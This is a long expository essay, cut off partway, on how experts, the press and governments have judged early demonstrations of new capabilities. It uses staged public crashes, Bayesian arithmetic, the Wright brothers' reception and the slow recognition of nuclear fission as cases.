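# How fields have judged early demonstrations of new capabilities

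## What an early demonstration shows and how it can be misread

An early demonstration shows, in a limited way, that people can do something new, even though it is not yet useful, cheap or reliable. In 1903 the Wright brothers' powered aeroplane stayed in the air for less than a minute. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated several dozen Russian sentences into English. Some claimed demonstrations cannot be reliably repeated. In 1989 two chemists in Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, but most of the laboratories that tried to reproduce the result failed.

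The reception of a demonstration is what the relevant field, the press and the authorities believed and did about it in the following years. Receptions matter because people often have to make decisions about money, regulation or defence while the evidence is thin and the people who know most about it are usually the ones making the claim.

### Two questions in one

People judging an early demonstration have to decide whether it happened as described and what it implies about what comes next. They tend to answer both questions at once, although the evidence for each is different. Witnesses, instruments and the demonstrator's honesty bear on whether it happened. What comes next depends on the steps that remain and whether anyone knows how to take them.

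In his 2017 essay *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans looked at how people dismiss a new invention as a toy. They may mean that it doesn't work, or that it wouldn't matter if it did. Evans pointed out that "it doesn't work today" is often true but has no predictive value, and neither does the usual retort that everything failed to work once. The useful question is whether there is a roadmap, meaning a known way to improve the present version.

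The same essay shows how a critic can describe a technology correctly and still misjudge its future. Evans granted that by 2017 software could transcribe speech accurately and turn it into a structured query. But no system could answer whatever a person might ask, and Evans judged that voice interfaces would need general AI, "at best" a few decades away, to be useful outside a few niches. That forecast was wrong, because large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text) now answer open-ended spoken questions for a mass public.

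Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake, the first-step fallacy, which treats early success as evidence that the remaining steps can be taken the same way. The rocket pack of 1960, like the Wrights' machine, carried one person a few hundred metres. It flew for 21 seconds, because that was all the fuel a person could carry. More fuel added weight, which required still more fuel. According to Evans, nearly sixty years of further work extended the flight to about 30 seconds. Anyone who inferred from the first flight that commuters would soon be using rocket packs had committed this fallacy.

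### Four receptions, and the problem of timing

Setting what the field believed against what followed gives four cases.

| | The field believed the claim | The field ignored or disbelieved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Roughly what people claimed came about** | Rightly accepted | Missed |
| **Far less came about, or far later** | Overrated | Rightly rejected |

A demonstration counts as "missed" only if it was real and important, and people could have checked it at the time. A field that had no means of checking may have been unlucky, but it did not misjudge the evidence it had. An "overrated" demonstration can still be real. The rocket pack was real, but anyone who expected it to lead to a new form of transport overrated it. The same demonstration can also earn several labels, since engineers may judge it correctly while newspapers overrate it and a ministry ignores it.

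Timing makes the table harder to use than it looks. Companies installed the first car phones in the late 1940s. The equipment filled the boot of a car, and a whole city could carry only dozens of calls at a time. Someone who saw one and predicted that everybody would have a mobile phone would eventually have been right. But as Evans tells it, nobody in 1948 could have started work on the improvements that mattered, because there was no workable route to them until the 1970s. Shrinking the device took the computer revolution, and fitting millions of calls into the available radio spectrum took cellular networks and then new ways to share a frequency.

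People who expected the car phone of 1947 to lead to pocket phones within ten years overrated it, even though pocket phones eventually arrived by other methods. Any judgment of how people received a demonstration therefore has to specify which claim they were making, including its date and method. Edison, for example, expected sound recording to be good for sermons. A sceptic who doubted the market for recorded sermons would have had a point, but would have missed the more important fact that people could now record sound at all.

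### Experiments and rehearsed displays

How much anyone can learn from a demonstration depends heavily on whether it was an experiment or a rehearsed display. The sociologist Harry Collins drew this distinction in a 1988 paper on public experiments. People run an experiment to find something out, and its outcome is uncertain. In what Collins called a demonstration, the performers have rehearsed, are confident of the result, and want to convince an audience. An early demonstration of a new capability can be either, so "display" is a safer word for what Collins meant.

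The physicists Berry and Popescu (2023), in *Discovery experiments and demonstration experiments*, distinguish experiments whose result nobody knows in advance from those that confirm what an established theory already predicts. If a confirming experiment gives the wrong answer, physicists conclude that they ran it badly and repeat it until the answer comes out right. Berry and Popescu see value in this because the failures teach people to build better instruments. Technology demos are tied less to established theory and more to persuasion. Newell (1975), in notes on designing demos of computer systems, advised that a demo's overall theme may be its real point, whatever the individual items appear to be about. Rosental (2019), in *Formuler des promesses technologiques à l’aide de démos*, treats technology demos as a way of making promises.

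Collins's two main examples were both televised in 1984. The Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran Britain's power stations, moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy steel flasks, which made the public uneasy. According to Discover, engineers had already dropped, burned and crashed a flask in earlier displays, but this had failed to reassure people. On 17 July, in Leicestershire, the board drove a diesel train into a flask at a hundred miles an hour. The crash wrecked the train but left the flask intact. Straight afterwards, the board's chairman, Walter Marshall, told the cameras that anyone who wasn't convinced by this would not be convinced by anything (Collins and Pinch 2002, *Crash!*).

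The crash took place just as viewers saw it, but it was weak evidence either way about the safety of nuclear transport. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, list what experts from the environmental group Greenpeace noticed. There were no rails beyond the point of impact that could have pierced the flask. The organisers had also removed the wheels from the flask's wagon, which might have dug into the ground and made the blow worse. Greenpeace was not a neutral party, but the missing rails and wheels were visible on film. When Collins showed the film to university audiences and asked them to criticise it without prompting, they always overlooked these features. The omissions do not show that the flasks were dangerous. However, IFLScience concedes that the crash taught engineers little that ordinary tests could not have.

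The American case was the opposite. On 1 December 1984, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) crashed a remotely piloted Boeing 720 in the California desert, with 75 dummies aboard. Its tanks were full of anti-misting kerosene, which was meant to prevent the fireball that kills people in otherwise survivable crashes. The additive had already suppressed fire in simulated impacts, according to NASA (2009), and crews had made fourteen test flights. Steel structures on the dry lake bed were meant to rip the wing tanks open. Much of the event was therefore rehearsed display. But a steel pylon went into one of the engines, the aircraft burned in front of the cameras, and newspapers reported that the fuel had failed.

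According to Collins and Evans, experts from ICI, the company that made the fuel, disagreed. They held that the crash was more severe than intended, that the fire was less severe than it looked, that some passengers could have got out, and that unburned fuel had helped to cool the flames at first. But ICI had a product to defend, and real accidents do not go to plan either. Collins and Evans use the case to show that television viewers were in no position to judge. That seems right, but the viewers' conclusion was defensible and close to the official one. According to Encyclopedia.pub's *Controlled Impact Demonstration*, the test went broadly to plan, and the FAA concluded that about a quarter of the passengers would have survived and that the fuel did not reduce the fire risk enough.

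Collins and Evans argue that the specialists closest to a dispute are slow to become certain because they keep hearing each other's objections. Scientists in neighbouring fields become certain sooner because they get only a summary. Collins calls this wider pattern "distance lends enchantment". Funders and officials have little use for the remaining doubts because they must say yes or no. Widespread confidence for or against a demonstration is therefore a poor guide to its strength.

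### How far one demonstration should move an observer

A short calculation gives a better guide. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an observer starts by giving some bold claim a 2% chance, perhaps because about one in fifty claims of that sort has held up in the past. (That share, taken over all comparable cases and not only the memorable ones, is the base rate.) The inventor then gives a demonstration that is five times likelier if the claim is true. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by the ratio:

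- Odds before: 2 to 98, or 1 to 49
- Odds after: 5 × 1 to 49, or 5 to 49
- Probability after: 5 / (5 + 49) ≈ 9.3%

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such claims, 20 are true and 980 are false. If half of the true claims and a tenth of the false ones produce a demonstration this good, the observer sees 10 demonstrations of true claims and 98 of false ones, so 9.3% of the 108 demonstrations are of true claims.

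The probability has more than quadrupled, but the claim is still probably false, so someone who says "I don't believe it" and someone who says "we had better check" may be reading the evidence equally well. A second independent demonstration of the same strength would raise the probability to 34%, and a third would raise it to 72%. The increase would be smaller if the same team were repeating the same mistake with the same apparatus.

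Staging lowers the ratio by making an impressive demonstration more likely when the claim is false. Suppose the inventor picks the conditions and shows only the runs that worked, so that a quarter of false claims, rather than a tenth, can produce an equally impressive display. The ratio drops from 5 to 2, and the observer should then put the probability that the claim is true at 3.9%. Repeating a procedure until it works does no harm when the theory behind it is secure, but it can mislead badly when the claim itself is in doubt. The flask crash had a related weakness. There were no rails to pierce the flask and no wheels to dig in, so a flask that would have failed in some ordinary accidents could well have survived this crash too.

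A history of fraud has the same effect. If honest error produces a convincing demonstration for 10% of false claims and fakery for another 30%, true claims are only 1.25 times as likely as false ones to produce one (50% against 40%), and the demonstration raises the probability that the claim is true only from 2% to about 2.5%. A field that impostors have fooled before has good reason to give little weight to the next announcement, even a genuine one. People with no technical knowledge can make part of this judgement by asking, as Collins and Evans suggest, whether the claimant has made unreliable claims before, whether the story is consistent, and whether it is worryingly self-serving.

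The remedy is a test that a fake would fail. Scientists have sometimes asked stage magicians to help with such tests, as they did when investigating Jacques Benveniste's claim that water keeps the effects of a substance after dilution has removed it. Collins and Evans accept that magicians have relevant expertise when fraud is possible, but suspect that scientists more often used them to avoid the slow work of proving that an effect does not exist.

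### What to ask of a demonstration

If outsiders with their own equipment and no stake in the result can repeat a demonstration, it is unlikely to have been staged. A failure to repeat it is harder to interpret. According to Cardiff University's summary of a 1975 paper by Harry Collins, a scientist whose result others cannot reproduce will say that they did the experiment badly. Experimenting is a skill, and the only direct sign that someone has done it properly is the right result, but the two sides disagree about what the right result is. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress, and said in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015) that such an argument can go on forever. One early failure should therefore count for little, though repeated failures by able groups should count for a good deal more.

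A demonstration is easier to interpret if someone other than the demonstrator chose the conditions and both sides agreed beforehand on what would count as failure. Because the Boeing hit the ground in a way nobody had specified, the fuel's makers could argue that the result showed little about their product.

The roadmap test is whether there was a known way to improve the result. It works better over five years than over fifty. The lack of a known way is good evidence that nothing much will happen soon, but weaker evidence about what people might later do by some other method, as happened with the car phone.

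Believing a false claim wastes money and the working lives of those who pursue it, while disbelieving a true one can leave a company or a country years behind, or without a defence it needed. A 9% chance that a claim is true is too low for an investor to stake a fortune on, but easily high enough for a laboratory to spend a week checking it. If the possible harm is grave enough, the same 9% chance can justify precautions before anyone is sure.

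## The Wright brothers' flights, 1903 to 1908

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, made the first controlled flights in a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk on the coast of North Carolina. They made four flights that morning, all straight into a strong wind. The first lasted 12 seconds, and the last covered 852 feet (260 metres) over the ground in 59 seconds. The brothers wrote in *The Early History of the Airplane* that they had invited everyone living within five or six miles, but only five people came out in the cold. One of them took a photograph. Soon after the last flight, a gust rolled the machine over and ended their flying for the year.

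The Wrights spent 1904 and 1905 in a cow pasture eight miles east of Dayton, where progress was slow. Invention & Technology's *How The Airplane Learned To Fly* counts 105 flights in 1904, totaling only 45 minutes in the air. On 20 September Wilbur flew the first full circle, and by the end of the year the best flights lasted five minutes. In tight turns the machine still sometimes slid to the ground whatever the pilot did. It took the brothers until late September 1905 to find that the lower wing was moving too slowly to hold itself up, and that the pilot could recover by pointing the nose down to gain speed. On 5 October Wilbur flew 24 miles in 38 minutes. Then the brothers packed the machine away and did not fly again until May 1908.

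### Why control was the hard part

Other inventors had worked mainly on lift and power, and none had a reliable way to keep a machine level in gusty air. Hiram Maxim's enormous machine, which he tested in England in the 1890s, pulled upwards hard enough to wreck the rails that held it down. The Wrights told a French editor in 1905 that engineers could have built a light enough engine fifty years before.

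The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal balanced his gliders by swinging his body, and died in a crash. His method could not work on a large machine, because the pilot's weight stays the same while the disturbing forces grow with the size of the wings and the speed of the wind. The Wrights instead twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and rose. But the steeper wing also met more resistance, so it slowed down and could drop. They fixed this with a movable rear rudder that worked together with the wings. In the autumn of 1902 they made nearly a thousand glides with this system before adding an engine.

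The summer of 1901 was the Wright brothers' low point. Their glider lifted far less than the published tables predicted, and it sometimes turned the wrong way. In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, Wilbur recalled telling Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The remark is weak evidence about expert forecasts, though writers on the subject often quote it. It is a seven-year-old memory of a private comment, which Wilbur told as a self-deprecating story when he was the most famous pilot in the world. He probably was discouraged, since the brothers' published account calls the 1901 experiments "far from encouraging". If he remembered correctly, someone who understood the problem better than almost anyone was badly wrong about the date. But he may have been grumbling rather than forecasting, and the brothers went on to measure dozens of wing shapes. He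 also made the remark before there was any powered flight to judge, so it doesn't show how experts treat a demonstration.

### What an outsider could know in 1904

The first reports were inaccurate. Wright Brothers History's *Collecting Wright Brother First Flight Magazines* (2025) shows that Scientific American repeated a newspaper story in which the machine started from the top of a sand dune, climbed to 60 feet and flew three miles. In January 1904 the brothers issued a correction, stating that they had started from level ground, risen eight or ten feet and covered 852 feet. The correction was mild evidence of honesty, since people who invent a flight have little reason to understate it. However, the brothers would not release pictures or a detailed description of the machine.

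Better evidence came from Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer and the leading authority on flying machines. He told a scientific meeting on 30 December 1903 that the brothers seemed to have produced a successful flying machine, and explained that they had mastered control before adding a motor. He had not seen the machine fly, but he had stayed at their camp and knew their gliding at first hand.

The failure of Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, made the Wrights' success harder to believe. His Aerodrome, which had $50,000 of government funding, fell into the Potomac River on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December, nine days before the Kitty Hawk flights. WETA's *The Langley Aerodrome* (2012) reports that the New York Times called the first attempt a "Flying Machine Fiasco". Langley blamed the launching gear and wanted to try again. *Rebuilding a Reputation*, a history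 of the Aerodrome, points to a photograph of the second attempt in which the rear wings have folded up. Langley's failure was weak evidence against the Wrights, because he had concentrated on power and they were working on a different problem. Still, it was natural to doubt that two bicycle makers could succeed where he had failed.

Newspaper readers had also seen such claims before. In August 1901 a paper in Bridgeport, Connecticut, reported that a local mechanic, Gustave Whitehead, had flown half a mile, and many other papers picked up the story. The next year Whitehead claimed a flight of seven miles. The curator Tom Crouch reviewed the evidence in Smithsonian magazine's *Air and Space Curator*. The Bridgeport reporter had named two other witnesses. One later said he had seen no flight, and in 1936 an interviewer could find nobody in Bridgeport who remembered the other. None of the powered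 machines Whitehead built after 1902 left the ground. Crouch has a conflict of interest, because his museum would lose the Wrights' aeroplane if it credited anyone else with the first flight. But Scientific American also rejected Whitehead's claims after rereading its own old articles, including the ones his supporters quote.

An outsider who knew only the newspaper reports therefore had good reason to disregard them, while one who had read Chanute should have thought it likely that the brothers had made a few short, straight flights. Neither had reason to believe in a practical aeroplane, because none existed yet. At the start of 1904, the Wrights had spent less than two minutes in powered flight and had never flown a turn.

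Some experts did miss evidence that already existed. Less than two months before the Wrights' first powered flights, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in print that a flying machine would fall like a dead weight as soon as it stopped, and that nobody had found a way to land one. By then the Wrights had landed a glider about a thousand times, and Octave Chanute had lectured in Paris on their gliding.

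### How far the brothers hid

Fred Kelly, the Wrights' authorised biographer, took Newcomb to be typical. In *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, he argues that the brothers were never secretive and that journalists made up the secrecy to excuse themselves. He has some good evidence. The pasture lay open beside a road and an electric railway, and in May 1904 the brothers invited the press. About a dozen reporters came, but there was too little wind, the engine misfired and the machine slid off the end of its track. A second attempt produced only a short hop, and the reporters lost interest.

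Dan Kumler, a former city editor of the Dayton Daily News, told Kelly that railway passengers used to come in and ask why the paper had nothing about the flights. "We just didn't believe it," Kumler said. Another editor, who often rode home with the brothers, felt sorry for them. When Wilbur told a reporter from that editor's paper that the brothers had flown in a circle, the reporter was not impressed, because the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont had already circled the Eiffel Tower. The reporter missed the difference between the Wrights' airplane and Santos-Dumont's airship, which was held up by gas.

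But Kelly overstates his case. The brothers asked the reporters of May 1904 to take no photographs, and at first they tried not to fly when a railway car was passing. Their friends had to keep quiet too. Chanute (1905), in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, called it "a perfect marvel" that they had stayed out of the newspapers for so long. A month later he wrote that Wilbur had given him permission to stop keeping the results secret. The brothers were secretive because they did not receive their patent until May 1906 and feared that a good look at the machine would show a rival how to control one.

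The Wrights guarded their design carefully but made only a half-hearted effort to hide their flights. Anyone curious enough to go to the field could have found out a great deal, as Amos Root did. Root sold beekeeping supplies in northern Ohio and published a magazine, Gleanings in Bee Culture. In September 1904, following a rumour, he drove about 200 miles over bad roads to see the brothers, and arrived in time for the first full circle. His report in the magazine, *Wright Brothers* (1905), came out on 1 January. Root told his readers that he had been "under a promise of secrecy" all summer, and he gave them first-hand details. He reported that the machine had pitched up and down like a boat until the brothers fixed fifty pounds of iron to its nose, and that the longest flight so far had lasted five minutes and four seconds.

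Root was a good witness, but he forecast poorly, thinking the world might soon have no need of good roads, railway tracks or bridges. He also compared his story to the *Arabian Nights*, which probably made it harder to believe. According to Kelly, Root sent his account to Scientific American and told the editor to use it freely, but the magazine didn't use it.

### The army's refusals

The US Army turned the brothers down twice in 1905. The correspondence appears in Dayton History Books' text of Kelly's biography, *The Wright Brothers*. In January the Wrights wrote through their congressman that they had made 105 flights in the past year and had a machine "fitted for practical use". The Board of Ordnance and Fortification, which had helped pay for Langley's Aerodrome, replied that it could not fund experiments and that their machine had evidently not reached "the stage of practical operation".

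In October the Wrights tried again, offering a machine that the army would not have to accept until it had flown at least 25 miles. The Board's reply opened with the same paragraph as its earlier one and asked for drawings. The brothers answered that they wanted no financial help, asked what performance the army required, and offered proof "whenever desired". On 24 October, less than three weeks after Wilbur had flown 24 miles, the Board declined to set any requirements until somebody had produced a machine that could fly horizontally with a man on board.

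The Board had some excuse. Langley had embarrassed it, cranks wrote to it regularly, and it was fair to ask for a demonstration. The brothers were also difficult to deal with. When a British military attaché asked that November to see a flight, they refused to fly until Britain agreed to buy the machine if it performed as promised. But the Army had spent $50,000 on the Aerodrome, and it could have sent an officer to Dayton to talk to witnesses. The brothers' terms also made deception unlikely, since they would earn nothing unless the machine flew.

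### Scientific American changes its mind

Scientific American called the Kitty Hawk flight successful in June 1904, although people sometimes cite it as having denied that the Wrights flew at all. It doubted their later claim to have flown 24 miles. On 13 January 1906 it printed *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance*, about a letter, published in a Paris motoring paper, from the brothers to a French army captain, Louis Ferber. The editors' main reasons for doubt were that American reporters could not have missed such flights near a fairly large town, and that the brothers would surely have gone to their own government before asking France for a million francs.

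Both reasons for doubt were sensible, but both rested on mistakes. A lack of press coverage is evidence against an event only if reporters would have covered it, and Dayton's reporters had mostly stopped looking, though one did write at length about the flight of 5 October. The brothers had approached their own government first, and they had told Ferber that France would have to pay the million francs only after a flight in front of its own officials.

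By this time Frank Lahm, an American member of the Aéro-Club de France, had already cabled his family in Ohio for the facts, and his brother-in-law, Henry Weaver, had spent Sunday 3 December 1905 in Dayton checking the claims. The account is from Dayton History Books. It was too late in the year to fly, so Orville took Weaver to meet people. A four-year-old boy ran about the room imitating the propellers. A farmer, Amos Stauffer, said that on 5 October he had gone on cutting corn while the machine circled for what seemed like half an hour. Weaver cabled the same day, "Claims completely verified."

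When Lahm read out Weaver's full report in Paris on 29 December, most of the club's aviation committee rejected it. They were sure that twelve horsepower was too little, and several had tried to fly and failed. Their practical experience misled them, because the Wrights had designed their propellers from theory and got about a third more useful work from them than Maxim or Langley had from theirs.

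In early January 1906, a reader who had seen only the letter to Ferber could reasonably have stayed undecided. A reader who had also seen Weaver's report, which three Paris papers printed at the turn of the year, should have thought the flights had probably happened. Scientific American was right to ask for "more light", but it could have asked Chanute before using the word "fabled" in a headline.

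In March the brothers gave the Aero Club of America the names of seventeen witnesses. Scientific American wrote to all of them and received eleven replies. Its 7 April article, *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances*, treated the flights as fact. The check took a few weeks and cost little. The brothers had chosen the witnesses, so the letters were not fully independent, but a hoax would have required eleven local people to lie in writing and give consistent accounts. If a sceptic gave the claim one chance in ten in January, and judged such letters a hundred times more likely if the flights were real, the odds would rise from 1 to 9 to 100 to 9, or about 92%.

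Many people still disbelieved the Wrights after that, though outright disbelief had become hard to defend. In February 1907 the Paris edition of the New York Herald ran an editorial headed "Flyers or Liars". Even those who believed the brothers did not always buy. A French government commission came to Dayton in the spring of 1906. One member, an officer who had watched an earlier French machine fail, thought flight impossible until witnesses and photographs convinced him. The commission urged the government to buy, but a crisis with Germany over Morocco was passing, the War Ministry kept raising its demands, and the option to buy lapsed.

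### The contract and the flights in France

In December 1907 the US Army did what the brothers had suggested two years before and invited bids for a machine that it would buy only if the machine passed a test. The machine had to carry two people for an hour and average forty miles an hour over a ten-mile course. Newspapers mocked the army for asking, and the American Magazine of Aeronautics wrote that no known machine could do it. Dayton History Books records 41 bids, mostly from cranks, which suggests that the Board often received implausible proposals. The army asked each bidder to deposit a tenth of the price, and only three did. It accepted the Wrights' bid of $25,000 in February 1908.

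In April 1908 the brothers went back to Kitty Hawk to practise, and they began flying on 6 May. A handful of reporters, afraid that the Wrights would not fly in front of strangers, hid in the woods and watched through field glasses. Then Orville prepared for the army's trials near Washington, and Wilbur went to France.

Wilbur Wright flew in public near Le Mans on 8 August 1908. French pilots were also flying by then, but they were afraid to tilt their machines and skidded round corners with the wings level. Wilbur banked steeply and flew where he liked. Van Hare (2016), in *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance*, quotes Léon Delagrange, one of the best French pilots, as saying, "We are beaten." The flight lasted less than two minutes. A farmer named Stauffer had watched an earlier flight about twenty times as long, but the crowd at Le Mans included members of the Aéro-Club.

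## Nuclear fission and the chain reaction, 1933 to 1942

In nuclear fission, a heavy nucleus such as uranium's splits into two nuclei of roughly similar size. Physicists first caused it by firing neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, at uranium. Each split releases about 200 million electronvolts, around fifty million times the energy released when a carbon atom burns.

Physicists in Rome first split uranium in 1934 without realizing it, unlike the Wrights, who knew what they had done but could not get others to believe it. For more than four years, nearly everyone in the field accepted the physicists' mistaken explanation of their results.

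### How a chain reaction grows

A splitting uranium nucleus also throws out neutrons, usually two or three, and each of them may split another nucleus. Some never do, because they escape from the material or because a nucleus absorbs them without splitting. Whether the reaction grows depends on the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another:

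k = neutrons released per fission × share of them that cause another fission

If each fission released only one neutron, k could never reach 1, because some neutrons always fail to cause another fission. With 2.5 neutrons per fission, k exceeds 1 once more than 40% of them cause another fission. Engineers can raise that share by using purer materials or a larger mass, from which a smaller proportion of the neutrons escapes.

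Suppose 1,000 neutrons start the reaction, and k is just below or just above 1.

| Generation | Neutrons if k = 0.98 | Neutrons if k = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100th | 133 | 7,245 |
| 500th | none | about 20 million |

When k is 2, the growth is far faster. The physicist Edward Teller explained on Web of Stories that one neutron becomes a thousand after ten steps and a million after twenty.

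An onlooker waiting for useful power would therefore see almost nothing until k passed 1, but someone who could measure k would know how close the reaction was to sustaining itself.

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933. The year before, at Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, James Chadwick had identified the neutron and two other colleagues had split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons. Newspapers wrote of boundless energy. But protons carry a positive charge, so nuclei repel them, and very few hit their target. Each hit released a great deal of energy, but accelerating all the protons that missed used far more (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986).

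*Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, reprints The Times' report of Rutherford's remarks. He called splitting the atom "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy", and said that anyone who looked to it for power "was talking moonshine". Badash and colleagues quote a version that includes the words "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge", an important qualification that shorter reports left out. In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved the hopes of such power to be moonshine.

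Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in London. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalled thinking it over as he walked and stopping for a red light at Southampton Row. As he crossed, it occurred to him that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction, if there was enough of it in one place. Nuclei do not repel neutrons, so neutrons would avoid the main obstacle that Rutherford's protons faced. The exact date of the idea is disputed, but Rutherford's remark seems to have prompted it.

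In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs and knew what the idea might lead to. Other physicists showed little interest. Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas in England". Their lack of interest was reasonable, because Szilard did not know of any element that would work. His first candidate, beryllium, looked suitable only because the published mass of helium was wrong, and parts of the patent relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work.

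Rutherford was right about proton beams. In 1933 nobody had a better method, and there was no demonstration for him to miss. But a footnote to Szilard's *Reminiscences* quotes a 1939 biography in which Rutherford goes further, saying that people could not control atomic energy to any commercial extent and were "not likely ever to be able to do so". If he said that, he made a forecasting error by judging the goal by the method then in use, although his own laboratory had discovered the neutron, which would make another method possible.

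According to *Advent calendar #23*, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford saw how neutrons might release nuclear energy but played down the prospect because he feared a terrible new weapon. Rutherford did say publicly in 1916 that he hoped nobody would release this energy until people had learned to live in peace. But he was just as dismissive in private. He wrote to a friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that if it were feasible it would have happened long ago on so old a planet, and added, "I sleep quite soundly at nights." This was before the neutron was discovered, so he may have changed his mind later. Still, irritation with the newspapers is a simpler explanation, and Badash and colleagues think it the probable one.

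### The experiments of 1934

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome spent the spring of 1934 firing neutrons at one element after another. In many of the heavier elements, the nucleus absorbed a neutron and one of its neutrons then turned into a proton, which moved the atom up one place in the periodic table. Uranium, number 92, was the heaviest element known, so the same process should have turned it into a new element, number 93.

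The uranium became radioactive, but with at least five different half-lives (the time it takes half of a radioactive substance to decay). Fermi (1934), in *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92*, described the group's attempt to identify the substance with a half-life of 13 minutes. They dissolved the uranium in acid, added a manganese salt, and turned the manganese into a solid, which took much of the 13-minute radioactivity with it. They showed that known heavy elements behaved differently. This let them rule out most of the elements from lead (atomic number 82) to uranium, and they suggested that the substance might be an element beyond uranium.

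Fermi wrote that one of his supporting tests was not very strong evidence, but others were less careful. In June 1934, TIME's *Science* (1934) ran the headline "93rd Element?", and the next year Science News published *Element 93 Discovery Is Now Confirmed by American* (1935). According to Pearson's *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission* (2015), the scientists who took up the work after Fermi accepted the new elements uncritically.

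Ida Noddack, a German chemist who had helped discover rhenium, objected within months that Fermi had no reason to stop at lead and should have compared his substance with every known element. Cordeiro, Ferreira and Soares (2025) translate her paper in full in *Fissão nuclear e transurânicos em nove traduções*. She also tested his method by dissolving a few milligrams of nearly every stable element in nitric acid and repeating the manganese precipitation. Titanium, tungsten, platinum and several others precipitated almost completely, as did polonium, a heavy element that Fermi had skipped, so the fact that his substance precipitated with manganese proved very little.

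Noddack then offered another explanation, that a heavy nucleus hit by neutrons might break into several large fragments, which would be isotopes (varieties) of known elements far from uranium in the periodic table. She was right, but she gave no mechanism and did no experiment to look for the fragments.

Leading researchers in the field knew of her suggestion. Physics Today's *Explaining a few discoveries* reports that she sent copies of the paper to Fermi and to Otto Hahn, a leading radiochemist in Berlin. The main group in Paris also knew of it. Szilard did not, and Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, thinks he would surely have pursued it if he had.

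### Why nobody followed it up

Every nuclear reaction then known changed an element by only one or two places in the periodic table. George Gamow's theory of radioactive decay seemed to explain why. In this theory, a charged fragment has to get through an electrical barrier to leave the nucleus, and its chance of doing so falls steeply as its charge rises. Pearson calculates that on this theory a uranium nucleus hit by a slow neutron would be 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as likely to split in half as to emit an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus. But the calculation treated the fragment as a ready-made piece that the neutron knocked out of an otherwise undisturbed nucleus, and did not cover a nucleus that changed shape as a whole.

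Researchers were also misled because chemists placed element 93 below rhenium in the periodic table and expected the two to behave alike. Emilio Segrè, who worked in Fermi's group, points out in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (1989) that splitting uranium produces technetium, element 43, which does behave like rhenium. The group had therefore found the chemistry it expected of element 93, but in technetium. The real element 93 resembles the rare earths, a possibility the chemist Aristid von Grosse had raised in 1934.

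Noddack's reputation probably also counted against her. She and her husband had earlier announced the discovery of element 43 but never produced convincing evidence. Cordeiro and colleagues also mention that many of her peers thought her disagreeable and a Nazi, but consider the lack of a physical explanation the strongest reason for the neglect. Her record was a reason to distrust her reports of new elements, but a poor reason to ignore a gap she had pointed out in someone else's proof, since any chemist could check it by reading the two papers.

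An ionisation chamber, which records the electric charge that a passing particle frees in a gas, could have shown that the nucleus was splitting, because the fragments would produce far larger pulses than any alpha particle. Pearson judges that this experiment was no harder in 1935 than in 1939. Fermi's group nearly did it by accident. They put uranium in front of such a chamber to look for new alpha particles, but covered the uranium with thin aluminium foil to block the ordinary ones, and the foil stopped the fragments too. Segrè had heard that a Swiss group did see the large pulses but blamed a faulty detector, and he could not say that his own group would have understood them.

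Physicists had good reason to think fission very unlikely, but the test was easy enough to be worth doing anyway. They could also have followed Noddack's other advice, to check the lighter elements, without taking fission seriously. The field wrongly credited Fermi's 1934 experiments with discovering elements heavier than uranium and overlooked their demonstration of fission.

More warning signs followed. In 1936 the Berlin chemist Fritz Strassmann thought he had found barium, element 56, in irradiated uranium. His colleague Lise Meitner, a physicist, told him to leave that to the physicists and "throw your results in the garbage can". By 1938 Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savić in Paris had found a product that behaved like lanthanum, element 57. Hahn, Meitner and Strassmann kept adding new heavy elements and new varieties of them to account for the radioactivity. By late 1938 Hahn and Strassmann's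 scheme had sixteen varieties.

### The barium result

Hahn and Strassmann thought that some of these products were radium. They used barium to collect the supposed radium from the solution, because the two elements behave much alike. Crystallising the mixture in stages can distinguish them, since radium gathers in some batches of crystals more than in others. In December 1938 their supposed radium stayed evenly spread through the barium. As a control, they mixed it with genuine radium and repeated the procedure. The genuine radium separated from the barium as usual, but the supposed radium did not.

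In *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation*, Hahn and Strassmann (1939) wrote that as chemists they ought to call the irradiation product barium, but that as "nuclear chemists" they could not yet take a step that went "against all previous experience in nuclear physics". They submitted the paper on 22 December 1938, the day after Szilard's letter to the Admiralty. Fermi had received the Nobel Prize on 10 December, partly for producing new radioactive elements.

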